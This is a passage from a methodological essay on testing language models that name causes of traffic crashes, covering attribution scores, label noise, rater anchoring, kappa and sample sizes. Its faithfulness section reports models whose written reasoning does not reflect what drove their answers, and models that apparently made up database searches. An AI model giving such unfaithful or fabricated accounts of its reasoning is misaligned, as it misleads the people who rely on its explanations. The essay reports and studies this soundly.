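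Turpin, Michael and colleagues raised this problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that the position of answer options and the examples in the prompt influence a model's reasoning. For instance, if "A" is the right option in every example, a model may choose "A" again and then justify it with an argument about the question itself. In a more recent case, models in Ahmed and colleagues' medical test apparently made up database searches.

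Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested what fine-tuning does to such reasoning. One of their models was Llama 3 8B, tuned with QLoRA, as in the freeway study. They used three tests:

- Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer. If the answer is the same, the missing steps probably had no effect.
- Replace the later steps with meaningless filler. Again, an unchanged answer suggests that those steps had no effect.
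- Reword the later steps without changing their meaning. Here the answer should stay the same, because a model that follows the argument shouldn't depend on its exact wording.

If a six-step argument already leads to the final answer after step two, only two-sixths of it counts as faithful by the cutting test.

Fine-tuning Llama on medical exam questions or everyday reading questions generally made its reasoning less faithful. Results were similar with LoRA ranks of 8, 16 and 32. GPT-4 hardly changed, but much of its written reasoning seemed to have little effect on its answers even before fine-tuning. The training examples contained answers without reasoning, except on math problems, which may partly explain these results.

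One exam question described a man with a painful eye and mentioned a photograph, which the model didn't receive. The untuned Llama wrote that the photograph showed an ulcer typical of herpes simplex, argued for that diagnosis, and then chose herpes zoster, a different disease. Its reasoning was neither grounded nor faithful. The fine-tuned version wrote step after step about how serious the man's pain and blurry vision were, with hardly any reasoning.

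*InstructReplay* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning on short answers can damage a model's written reasoning. Three models were each trained on 9,600 factual question-and-answer pairs in two subjects. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the untuned models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After training, the models tended to answer briefly, which disrupted their step-by-step reasoning. A lab that wants full explanations shouldn't train only on short answers.

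Lobo and colleagues note that these measures are still at an early stage. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the explanation is false. If a crash record includes "under the influence of alcohol", a model may settle on alcohol at once. An explanation that names alcohol would then be correct about what influenced the answer, even if the written steps had no effect on it. Changing the record is therefore the more useful test for crashes.

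Models can also be trained directly for faithful reasoning. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), this worked on one set of questions but lowered accuracy by about 20%. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence that such gains are real. Training to improve measures based on the written reasoning also improved measures based on the model's internal parameters in 40 of 48 cases, so the models weren't simply learning to pass one particular test.

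### Scoring each part of a crash report

Attribution measures how much each part of the input changes the model's prediction, without using a written explanation. In *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system called TrafficSafe that does this for crash reports. They turned 58,903 records from Washington State and Illinois into text and used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 models to predict each crash's severity, number of injuries and type. Unlike the freeway model, these models were trained on labeled crashes rather than papers.

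TrafficSafe uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. The program adds the parts of the report in different orders and measures how much each addition changes the probability of the predicted outcome. A part's score is the average change in probability from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

Here is an invented example with the three facts from the Sunday crash. The model predicts whether the crash was serious.

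| Facts in the prompt | Probability of a serious crash |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 |
| Wet road | 0.07 |
| Roadworks | 0.13 |
| Wet road and roadworks | 0.13 |
| Alcohol | 0.40 |
| Alcohol and wet road | 0.40 |
| Alcohol and roadworks | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.73 |

Three facts have six possible orders. Alcohol comes first in two of them and adds 0.30 each time. It adds 0.33 when it follows only the wet road, 0.63 when it follows only the roadworks, and 0.60 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its score is the average of the six:

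(0.30 + 0.30 + 0.33 + 0.63 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 6 = 0.46

The same method gives the roadworks a score of 0.19 and the wet road a score of −0.02. The three scores add up to 0.63, equal to the rise from 0.10 to 0.73. Removing one fact at a time from the full record would give scores of 0.60, 0.33 and −0.03. These add up to 0.90, more than the actual rise, because this method counts the combined effect of alcohol and roadworks twice.

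The number of combinations doubles with each added part. TrafficSafe divides an Illinois report into 12 groups of sentences and a Washington report into 14, so an Illinois crash would have 4,096 combinations and a Washington crash 16,384. The program therefore estimates the scores from a sample of the combinations.

In one Washington crash, a driver going straight hit a vehicle turning left, and the model correctly predicted a serious injury. The driver's behavior, which included recklessness and excessive speed, scored 0.258. The information about the person, who wore no seat belt, scored 0.149, and the daylight and dry road scored −0.009. In an Illinois crash, a car hit an object in a work zone at 3 a.m., and the model correctly predicted that the crash was fatal. The driver's blood alcohol scored 0.284, and the work zone scored 0.462.

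A user can learn more about the model from these scores than from its own explanation, because the scores come from its behavior. But they depend on how the model reacts to incomplete reports, which may be quite unlike anything in its training. They also explain wrong predictions as readily as right ones. TrafficSafe's larger model predicted the severity correctly for 65% of the Washington test crashes and 55% of the Illinois ones.

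A lab could apply the same method to a model that names causes, using the probability of an answer such as "alcohol". As another test of faithfulness, it could then compare the highest-scoring parts of the record with those named in the explanation.

### Why a factor that moves a prediction may not be a cause

Even a perfect attribution score shows only which inputs influenced the model's prediction, not what caused the crash. For example, not wearing a seat belt makes injuries worse, so it should affect a prediction of severity, but it doesn't cause the vehicles to collide.

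A factor can push the frequency and severity of crashes in opposite directions. Wet roads may make crashes more frequent but less severe, because people drive more slowly in the rain. A model of severity would then give the wet road a negative score, as in the invented example, even though it helped cause the crash. TrafficSafe's data, like that of the severity studies the freeway paper cited, covers only crashes, so it can't show what makes a crash more likely.

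Some parts of a report describe consequences of the crash. The Washington driver was thrown from the vehicle, and TrafficSafe's example of its text format puts ejection under driver behavior, in the same sentence as reckless driving. Some of the 0.258 for driver behavior may therefore come from the ejection, which is strong evidence of a serious injury but does not explain why the vehicles collided.

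Alcohol tests may have a similar problem. In predictions of serious and fatal crashes, a positive blood alcohol reading below the legal limit scored about 0.45 on average, while the category "zero or not offered" scored close to zero. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of how dangerous even moderate drinking is. But police are probably more likely to test a driver after a severe crash, so the presence of a reading could itself predict severity. Separating drivers who tested at zero from those who took no test would help settle this.

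Zhao and colleagues also treat the model's confidence as a measure of real-world risk. For example, they report that a work zone scores 0.03 on average when the driver is sober but 0.22 when the driver has been drinking. That combination may well be dangerous, but they had balanced the data, which made severe crashes far more common there than on the road. A confidence of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean that 78% of similar crashes would be severe.

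The Illinois record shows that a factor's score can be a poor guide to whether it caused the crash. The record already listed improper lane usage as the primary cause and failing to reduce speed as the secondary one. The work zone scored higher than the driver's blood alcohol, which was 0.203, about two and a half times the legal limit. A reader who took the highest-scoring factor as the cause would blame the work zone, even though the driver was very drunk and had left the lane.

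## How often are zero-shot causes wrong, and by whose judgement?

The Illinois record already named a primary cause, so a reader could compare the model's scores with it. Most zero-shot studies have no such reference label, and nobody appears to have published an error rate for the task in the freeway crash study. Studies of simpler questions, such as what type of collision occurred, give a rough idea. Untuned models got those wrong in 9% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, the categories and the prompt. The answers counted as correct come from investigators, police officers or trained reviewers, who also make mistakes.

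### Where zero-shot errors come from

Wang, Kovaceva and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives*, had models classify crashes from summaries written by investigators for a US federal database. GPT-4o, without any training on crashes, got 90.9% right when choosing the manner of collision from seven options such as "rear-end" and "angle". The models also had to choose a detailed crash type for each vehicle from almost 100 types, which the prompt narrowed to 14 or fewer for any one vehicle. On two-vehicle crashes, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task was only 64.3%. Some types are hard to tell apart, such as leaving the road to the left after losing control and leaving it to the left while still in control.

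Causes overlap even more than collision types. A driver who hits the car ahead may have been distracted, following too closely, and driving too fast for the traffic. If the list of causes includes all three, a model can give a defensible answer that is counted as an error.

The wording of the prompt matters too. *Prompting or Fine-tuning?* (Susanti and Holsmoelle, 2025) reports a test of GPT-3.5-generation models with three prompts that asked whether a gene and a disease were causally linked. The F1 scores were 38, 43 and 64 out of 100. The first prompt left out the sentence that described the link, which explains some of the difference, but the prompts that scored 43 and 64 both included it.

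Wang and colleagues' prompt may have caused some errors. It assigns every collision at or near an intersection to "angle", and collisions elsewhere between vehicles going the same way to "sideswipe". Taken literally, these rules leave no room for rear-end crashes, although the prompt also defines that category. Models trained on labelled cases could learn to ignore the rules, but untuned models had only the conflicting instructions. The smallest untuned model, with about one billion weights, apparently answered "unknown" almost every time. It got 1.6% right, about the share of crashes labelled "unknown", and 0% when those crashes were excluded.

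Picking the most likely cause of each crash overstates how often common causes occur. Suppose that 60% of crashes with similar records result from inattention, 25% from following too closely and 15% from brake failure, and nothing in the records distinguishes them. A model that always names the most likely cause is right 60% of the time, but it attributes all of these crashes to inattention. Picking causes at random in those proportions gets the totals about right but identifies the cause of only 44.5% of individual crashes (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²). The freeway study used its answers to estimate the percentage of crashes due to each cause on a stretch of road, and such percentages can be badly wrong even when each answer is the best guess for its crash.

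Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, tested what six leading models do when a record doesn't contain the answer. The models read police narratives, averaging only 35 words, of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas and filled in six fields, such as light and road surface. The prompt included an instruction to use a special code if the narrative didn't give enough information to fill in a field.

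The models used that code for most of the values. They filled in only 25% to 43%, and 88% to 95% of those matched the state's database. For light conditions, all six models answered "unknown" in 99.5% of the crashes. Each model received a whole year's narratives at once, around 500, so it may have read them less carefully than it would have read a single one. Still, current models will decline to answer if the prompt offers that option. A prompt that only asks for the cause doesn't offer it, and most models in Ahmed and colleagues' medical test accepted most of the false hypotheses.

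### What labelled cases add

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned small models with LoRA on about 3,000 crashes whose collision types investigators had coded. Two other studies make similar comparisons. In *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2025) looked for secondary crashes, those caused by an earlier crash, in Kentucky police narratives that trained analysts had reviewed. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested whether models can identify the relationship between two people, places or other things named in a text.

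| Task | Zero-shot | Trained on labelled cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manner of collision (accuracy) | Llama 3.1 8B 34.3%, GPT-4o 90.9% | Llama 3.1 8B 96.1% |
| Detailed type, two-vehicle crashes (accuracy) | Llama 3.1 8B 18.9%, GPT-4o 64.3% | Llama 3.1 8B 77.3% |
| Secondary crash or not (F1) | Llama 3 70B 0.86 | RoBERTa, a small classifier, 0.90 |
| Relationships in general texts (F1) | GPT-5.4 0.69, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.66 | Qwen2.5 0.5B 0.83 |

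The untuned Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the freeway model, did very badly on both of Wang and colleagues' tasks, but after fine-tuning it beat GPT-4o on both. Model size still mattered. Wang and colleagues write that even their smallest tuned model can surpass GPT-4o, but it scored 51.4% on two-vehicle crashes, compared with GPT-4o's 64.3%.

All the tuned models in the table learned from texts labelled with the correct category, not from articles. The freeway model's training pairs had no such labels. Christou and Tsoumakas trained one model on a collection of raw literary texts and then on labelled examples, and it did not perform meaningfully better than with the labelled examples alone. This was a small test, but it gives little reason to expect that training on more papers can replace labelled crashes.

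A lab may not need many labels. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a model with three billion weights improved sharply at around 500 labelled crashes. Zhang and Chen describe an earlier project in which students took about three minutes per narrative to check 20 coded fields. Checking 500 crashes at that pace would take 25 hours. Labelling causes would take longer, because someone has to look beyond the narrative.

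### When the label is a driver's error

In *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for causes, rather than collision types, by using a field from Michigan's crash form in which the officer records the driver action most responsible for the crash. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on about 400,000 two-vehicle crashes and tested it on 87,347 others. The model chose the officer's category in 80% of the test crashes, compared with 71% for the best of four older machine-learning methods. The study gives no zero-shot score.

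The overall figure conceals very uneven results.

| Officer's category | Test crashes | Share the model got right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed and stopping violations | 35,118 | 96% |
| Right-of-way and traffic-control violations | 32,273 | 82% |
| Lane and direction violations | 8,426 | 75% |
| Errors in turning, backing or signalling | 5,355 | 51% |
| Careless or reckless driving | 2,515 | 0% |
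| No hazardous action | 2,120 | 14% |
| Both drivers acted hazardously | 1,540 | 2% |

The model almost never identified careless or reckless driving, which is close to what the freeway study calls risky driving. It assigned most of these crashes to the common categories. So labelled training doesn't remove the bias toward common answers, at least when the training data is this unbalanced. The average F1, with every category counted equally, was only 0.46.

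The test was also easier than real use. Chen and colleagues removed 282,573 records (about 15%) in which the officer's code was "other", "unknown" or otherwise unusable. These probably include many of the crashes that an investigator would most want help with.

### A model trained on in-depth investigations

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Crash Causation Chain Inference* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CrashCausation-Qwen14B, a model trained on records of in-depth crash investigations. The model turns each record into a chain of causes, following an established scheme called DREAM (Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method). The dataset has 4,000 cases, with reference chains that were produced semi-automatically and then reviewed by experts.

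The model's vehicle-node F1, which measures how well the individual links in its chains match the reference, is 0.824. A chain with the wrong root cause can still get partial credit on this measure. For example, if the reference for one driver is "phone use → missed the stopped traffic → braked too late" and the model gives "fatigue → missed the stopped traffic → braked too late", two of the three links match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

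The model's other main score, a chain-validity rate of 0.973, measures whether the chains follow the structure that DREAM allows. The fatigue chain might pass that test easily. Neither score can be compared with a zero-shot result on the same cases, so the scores don't show how much the training added.

This is still much better evidence than the freeway study's, because the model received detailed investigation records and its answers were scored against expert-reviewed causes. However, reviewers who start from a draft may leave some of its mistakes in place. Few crashes get an in-depth investigation, and a model that can condense one into a causal chain can't make up for its absence.

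### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who classify crashes will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share expected if each chose categories at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

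Suppose two raters agree on 85% of crashes, and each chooses "inattention" 90% of the time and "other" 10% of the time. By chance, both would choose "inattention" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "other" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 0.82 and

κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

The 85% sounds good, but when one rater chooses "other", the second rater agrees only a quarter of the time.

Bharati and colleagues' results show the same effect in real data. A program that always gave the most common value for each field, such as "daylight" or "dry", matched 76.5% of the official codes without reading anything. The best language model matched 38.5%, because every "unknown" counted against it. The program's kappa was 0, while the models' ranged from 0.10 to 0.28. But a crude set of keyword rules reached 0.26, better than all but two of the models.

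The models lost points here for following the instructions strictly. Nearly 98% of the crashes had no connection with a work zone, and a human coder would normally enter "no" when the narrative doesn't mention one. The models mostly entered "unknown", as the prompt allowed.

Kappa can also be high when a model fails on rare categories. The precision and recall that Chen and colleagues report imply a kappa of about 0.70 between their model and the officers, which most researchers would call substantial, even though the model missed nearly all the cases of careless and reckless driving. The freeway study's 88.89% can't be converted to a kappa, because kappa requires two independent sets of answers and the researchers were judging causes that the model had already proposed.

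### Four experts and fifty narratives

Experts can disagree with the labels and with each other. In *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025) asked four experts with at least five years' experience in crash analysis to read 50 police narratives from Iowa and decide whether each crash was related to an intersection. The experts matched the coded labels in 49%, 55%, 65% and 67% of cases, while random guessing would match about 50%.

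Deciding whether a crash is related to an intersection can be hard. The experts classified a crash as unrelated when a car slowing to turn was struck from behind and pushed into the intersection, because the impact happened before the car reached it. But they counted as related a crash 150 feet from an intersection, in which a car was turning left out of a parking lot. The officers or the state's coders may have used a different definition. Either way, experts would probably disagree even more about causes, because causes are defined more vaguely and narratives contain less evidence of them.

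Bhagat and colleagues' main claim is that the more accurate models, meaning those that better match the coded labels, agree less with experts. The table shows six of the nine models they tested.

| Model | Accuracy | "Agreement" | Kappa with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT sentence embeddings | 83.0% | 81.6% | 0.41 |
| BERT word embeddings | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.44 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 81.4% | 89.8% | 0.67 |
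| BERT, zero-shot | 58.4% | 89.8% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 92.4% | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus | 79.0% | 93.9% | 0.81 |

The evidence for an inverse relationship between accuracy and kappa is weak. The four trained classifiers differed by less than two points in accuracy. Among the four large language models, the two more accurate models had the higher kappas.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), a later study of the same Iowa data, repeats the claim, but its results mostly contradict it. Among eight properly trained models, those with higher F1 scores generally agreed more with experts, from a decision tree (F1 0.78, kappa 0.51) to BERT (F1 0.87, kappa 0.68). The exception was an untuned Qwen model, which had the lowest F1 of the nine models but the highest kappa (0.76). General language models may well read narratives more as experts do, but that is a narrower claim than the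 one the paper repeats.

A bigger problem is that Bhagat and colleagues give four different kappas for agreement among the same four experts: 0.58, 0.52, 0.25 and 0.20. They also report that pairs of experts agreed on about 62.5% of cases. If the two categories are about equally common, chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5, and 62.5% agreement gives a kappa of 0.25. Kappas of 0.52 and 0.58 would need 76% and 79% agreement, so the two lower figures are more believable.

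If the experts agreed that little, no model could agree with them nearly as often as the table suggests. On a yes-or-no question, the most any answer can achieve depends on how the four experts voted:

| Vote | Pairs of experts who agree | Experts that one answer can match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 0 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 to 1 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 to 2 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

An average of 62.5% leaves a model the most room if the experts were unanimous on a quarter of the crashes and split 3 to 1 on the rest. A model that always sided with the majority would then match the individual experts in

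0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 75% ≈ 81%

of comparisons. With the reported share of ties, about 12%, the limit drops to 79%. Even the highest of the four kappas would raise it only to about 90%. Claude's 93.9% therefore can't be its average agreement with the individual experts.

It probably isn't agreement with the experts' majority vote either. That vote matched the coded labels in 61% of cases, excluding ties, while Claude matched them in 79%. If both figures come from the same 50 narratives, as the paper implies, Claude and the majority could have agreed at most about 85% of the time.

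The paper never defines the "Agreement" column. For the experts, it gives their match with the coded labels, so the column apparently mixes two measures. Most of its entries are multiples of 1/49, although the study describes 50 narratives. A model may have received credit for matching any of the four experts. Any answer would then count as a match whenever the experts were split, and a coin toss would score roughly 86%. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain the kappas. The paper's other 94% figure, 94.3%, is the average agreement between pairs of language models and doesn't involve the experts.

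So the column is not evidence that language models can stand in for experts, although Bhagat and colleagues recommend using them to validate other models. The experts' poor match with the coded labels is the more useful finding, though it comes from only 50 narratives.

### Errors in the police codes

Some coded fields are very unreliable. Zhang and Chen cite a statewide analysis of Kentucky crashes from 2015 to 2017, which found that only 8% to 13% of the crashes coded as secondary really were. Many officers apparently took the form's "Secondary Collision" field to mean a second impact within the same crash. They also left many true secondary crashes unmarked. A model that identified every secondary crash correctly would have scored poorly against that field.

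More often, officers leave a factor out. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, review decades of studies and conclude that coded fields miss real factors far more often than they record false ones. Suppose that narratives mention distraction in 20% of crashes, but officers filled in the distraction field for only half of those. A model that read every narrative perfectly would agree with the field in 90% of cases. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so

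κ = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.62

Half of the model's "distraction" answers would count as false alarms, though it had made no mistakes.

Rafe and Das measured this effect on Texas crashes. They used Jev, a model that chooses from fixed options and gives a probability for each answer, to code 195,857 narratives. They compared its answers with the coded fields and with 2,416 judgements by people who read the narratives without seeing the model's answers. Scoring against the coded fields understated the model's performance by a median of 0.26 in kappa. Against the human judgements, Jev's F1 was 0.908, and one of two leading general models scored 0.059 higher.

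Adding the narrative information raised the number of injury and fatal crashes attributed to nine factors by 10,747 a year. But the readers judged only what the narrative stated, so if a driver lied to the officer about using a phone, even a reader who made no mistakes would record the false account.

Alcohol codes have similar gaps. Shihab and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 2,767 Iowa crashes in which the narrative and the alcohol code disagreed, and they give the mismatch rate as 24%. That rate implies a group of about 11,500 crashes, perhaps those with some sign of alcohol, rather than all 371,062 records.

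Tuned models sometimes correct the labels. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a car left the road on a curve, hit an embankment and only then began to spin. The investigator had coded this as leaving the road after losing control. The tuned model chose the code for a controlled departure, which the database's manual prescribes when in doubt. But if reviewers accept such corrections one at a time, after seeing the model's answer, they can easily excuse its mistakes.

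Random errors in training labels do little harm because they largely cancel out. When Wang and colleagues assigned random labels to up to 30% of their training crashes, accuracy on correctly labelled crashes hardly fell. The errors in police codes are not random, because officers tend to misread the same field or omit the same factor. A model trained on Kentucky's uncorrected codes would learn that a second impact makes a crash "secondary", and testing it against the same codes would not reveal the mistake.

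## How should a system without reference labels be tested?

A lab that can't trust the police codes has to get its reference labels from experts. It should ask them for the cause of each crash before they see the model's answer. Asking them afterwards whether the answer is reasonable is quicker, but they may accept an answer that differs from the cause they would have given.

### Why experts should answer first

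In the freeway study, six researchers judged finished answers. Several causes can be reasonable for the same crash, so experts who judge this way could give full marks to a model that is wrong every time.

Seeing an answer also changes what people think is right, because they tend to stay close to the first answer they meet. Psychologists call this anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much it can raise a model's score. They had online workers assign themes to 200 quotes from community discussions about COVID-19. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of workers who saw only the quotes and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had also seen GPT-4's suggestions, although GPT-4's answers were the same. With the suggestions, the number of quotes given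 the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, and the workers saved no time.

These workers weren't experts, and the themes were subjective. But experts anchor too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. A common measure of anchoring is

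weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the expert has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the expert's final estimate nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did. The AI improved the results overall, but in about 7% of assessments an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one.

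An expert can't settle on a midpoint between two causes, so they either keep their answer or switch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the worrying cases, where the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians who thought none of the sources supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians already convinced by the answer may have rated its sources more generously. Still, a crash explanation that cites a real paper could easily lead a rater to abandon a correct answer in the same way.

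Training people to be critical doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Physicians who received ChatGPT-4o's ordinary advice on six cases scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

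Anchoring isn't inevitable, though. For *Digital Registrar*, pathologists extracted details from 893 cancer reports with a model's suggestions in view, and from 196 of the same reports without them. Kappa differed by only 0.015 on average. An expert can read an answer that is written in the document, but the cause of a crash often isn't written anywhere.

### Explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

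Raters who also see the model's explanation have even more reason to agree. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed members of the public answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, both with the model's usual explanation, participants were more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time. Chance would be 50%, and the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

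The models in that experiment are old, but newer studies had similar results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct.

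*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) has a more encouraging result, from questions in the US law school entrance exam. People who saw only the model's answer recovered from 27.5% of its errors, and those who also saw its explanation recovered from 47.5%. These questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can find the faulty step in an explanation. If a crash record has no information about the driver's attention, a reader may find no fault in an explanation that blames inattention, even if it is wrong.

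### A workable test

A lab could test its model like this:

1. Write a definition of each cause. The one for inattention should state whether it includes phone use, what evidence it requires and what to do when two causes apply. *Thomson* (2026), which includes a workflow for expert labelling, recommends screening the draft for common gaps before using any expert time.
2. Draw a random sample of all the crashes that the results are supposed to cover. Keep these crashes out of the prompts and the training data, because, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), such leaks can inflate a model's score.
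3. Give at least two raters the full file on each crash, with the officer's narrative and diagram as well as the coded fields. They work separately and don't see any model's answer.
4. Let the raters answer "undetermined", and give the models the same option.
5. Have another expert settle disagreements, also without seeing a model's answer. Keep the original answers, because kappa has to come from those.
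6. Run four systems on the same crashes: the fine-tuned model, the same model without fine-tuning, a current general model, and a simple rule that repeats the coded fields.

The untuned model shows what the papers added, and the general model shows whether the specialist was worth building.

Blinding has to work in both directions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used a customized GPT-4 that, in one version of the trial, received a doctor's diagnoses along with the case. Its instructions were to analyze the case independently first. Yet all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in its own list in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% of matched cases in which it went first. So the prompts in a test must not contain the experts' answers. (For everyday use the order may matter less. The doctors scored 85% when the AI went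 first and 82% when it went second, which isn't a significant difference.)

If the lab also wants ratings of the explanations, it should collect them after the raters have recorded their causes, and mix the four systems' texts together with the systems' names removed. Raters may still recognize a model's style. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for medical studies, suggests asking raters whether they could tell which system wrote a text. The lab can also test the explanations without reference labels by changing fields of the record and by checking the references.

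### How many crashes?

For a simple random sample, the number of labelled crashes needed for a margin of error E at the usual 95% level is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected accuracy. A lab with no idea what to expect can use 0.5, which gives the largest n.

| Margin of error | Crashes needed if accuracy is near 50% | Crashes needed if accuracy is near 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±10 points | 97 | 62 |
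| ±7 points | 196 | 126 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 683 |

If two raters each need ten minutes per crash, 385 crashes take about 130 hours in total. That is much longer than the hour it took to train the model, but it would cost far less than rebuilding a freeway segment for the wrong reason.

Small collections need fewer labels. If there are N crashes in total, the lab can divide n, the number of labels, by 1 + (n − 1)/N. This reduces 385 labels to 312 for the 1,631 crashes on the freeway study's stretch of Interstate 4, and to 87 for the 112 crashes that the model analyzed. In the second case, the lab might as well label all 112.

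If the experts can't determine the cause of 30% of the crashes, the lab needs a sample of 550 to end up with 385 usable labels. If the model attributes 3% of crashes to fatigue, a sample of 385 will contain about 12 of these, too few to show how often that attribution is right. The lab can sample extra crashes from that group, as long as it gives them less weight when it calculates the overall accuracy.

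Comparing two systems on the same crashes is more efficient than comparing them on separate samples, because only the crashes on which exactly one system is right affect the difference. Suppose that in a sample of 400, the fine-tuned model alone is right on 40 crashes and the simple rule alone on 25. The model leads by 15 crashes, or 3.75 points, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(40 + 25 − 15²/400) / 400 ≈ 3.9 points

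So even with 400 labelled crashes, the model might be no better than the rule.

### How errors distort the totals

A lab often wants to know what share of all crashes inattention caused, as well as how often the model is right. The error in the model's estimate of that share depends on its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of inattention crashes that the model labels as inattention, and specificity is the share of all other crashes that it labels as something else.

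Suppose experts label a random sample of 200 crashes, with these invented results:

| | Experts: inattention | Experts: another cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model: inattention | 98 | 58 |
| Model: another cause | 5 | 39 |

Sensitivity is 98/103, or about 0.95, and specificity is 39/97, or about 0.40. The model outputs "inattention" for 156 of the 200 crashes (78%), the same share as in the freeway study's first segment.

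The observed share is made up of correct answers and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

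Here that is (0.78 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.35, or about 51%. A model that identifies nearly every inattentive driver can still overstate how common inattention is by about half, because it also attributes most of the other crashes to inattention.

When the model is poor, the correction's denominator is small, which makes the correction unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The specificity in the example comes from only 97 crashes, so it has a margin of error of about 10 points. The true share would be 62% at a specificity of 0.50 and 32% at 0.30.

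The correction fails completely when the model never names a particular cause. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem for AI judges that monitor other AI systems. If a judge reports a fault rate of 0%, its users can't put any limit on the true rate without independent data from people. Similarly, a model that never answers "brake failure" provides no evidence that brakes rarely fail.

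*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on 65,704 pairs of comments, each from different reviewers of the same paper. GPT-5.4 judged whether the comments in each pair were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so the correction was fairly stable. To get a confidence interval, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing both the papers and the two error rates. This assumes that the error rates were the same across all the pairs.

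That assumption is doubtful for crashes. A model with a field for alcohol will rarely misclassify a drunk driver as inattentive, but it may often misclassify a driver who followed too closely. Suppose that inattention causes half of the crashes both by day and at night, and that sensitivity is 0.95 at both times. Suppose also that specificity is 0.70 at night but 0.40 by day, because more of the other crashes at night involve alcohol. The model will then attribute 77.5% of daytime crashes and 62.5% of nighttime crashes to inattention, a 15-point gap that comes entirely from its errors.

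### Prediction-powered inference

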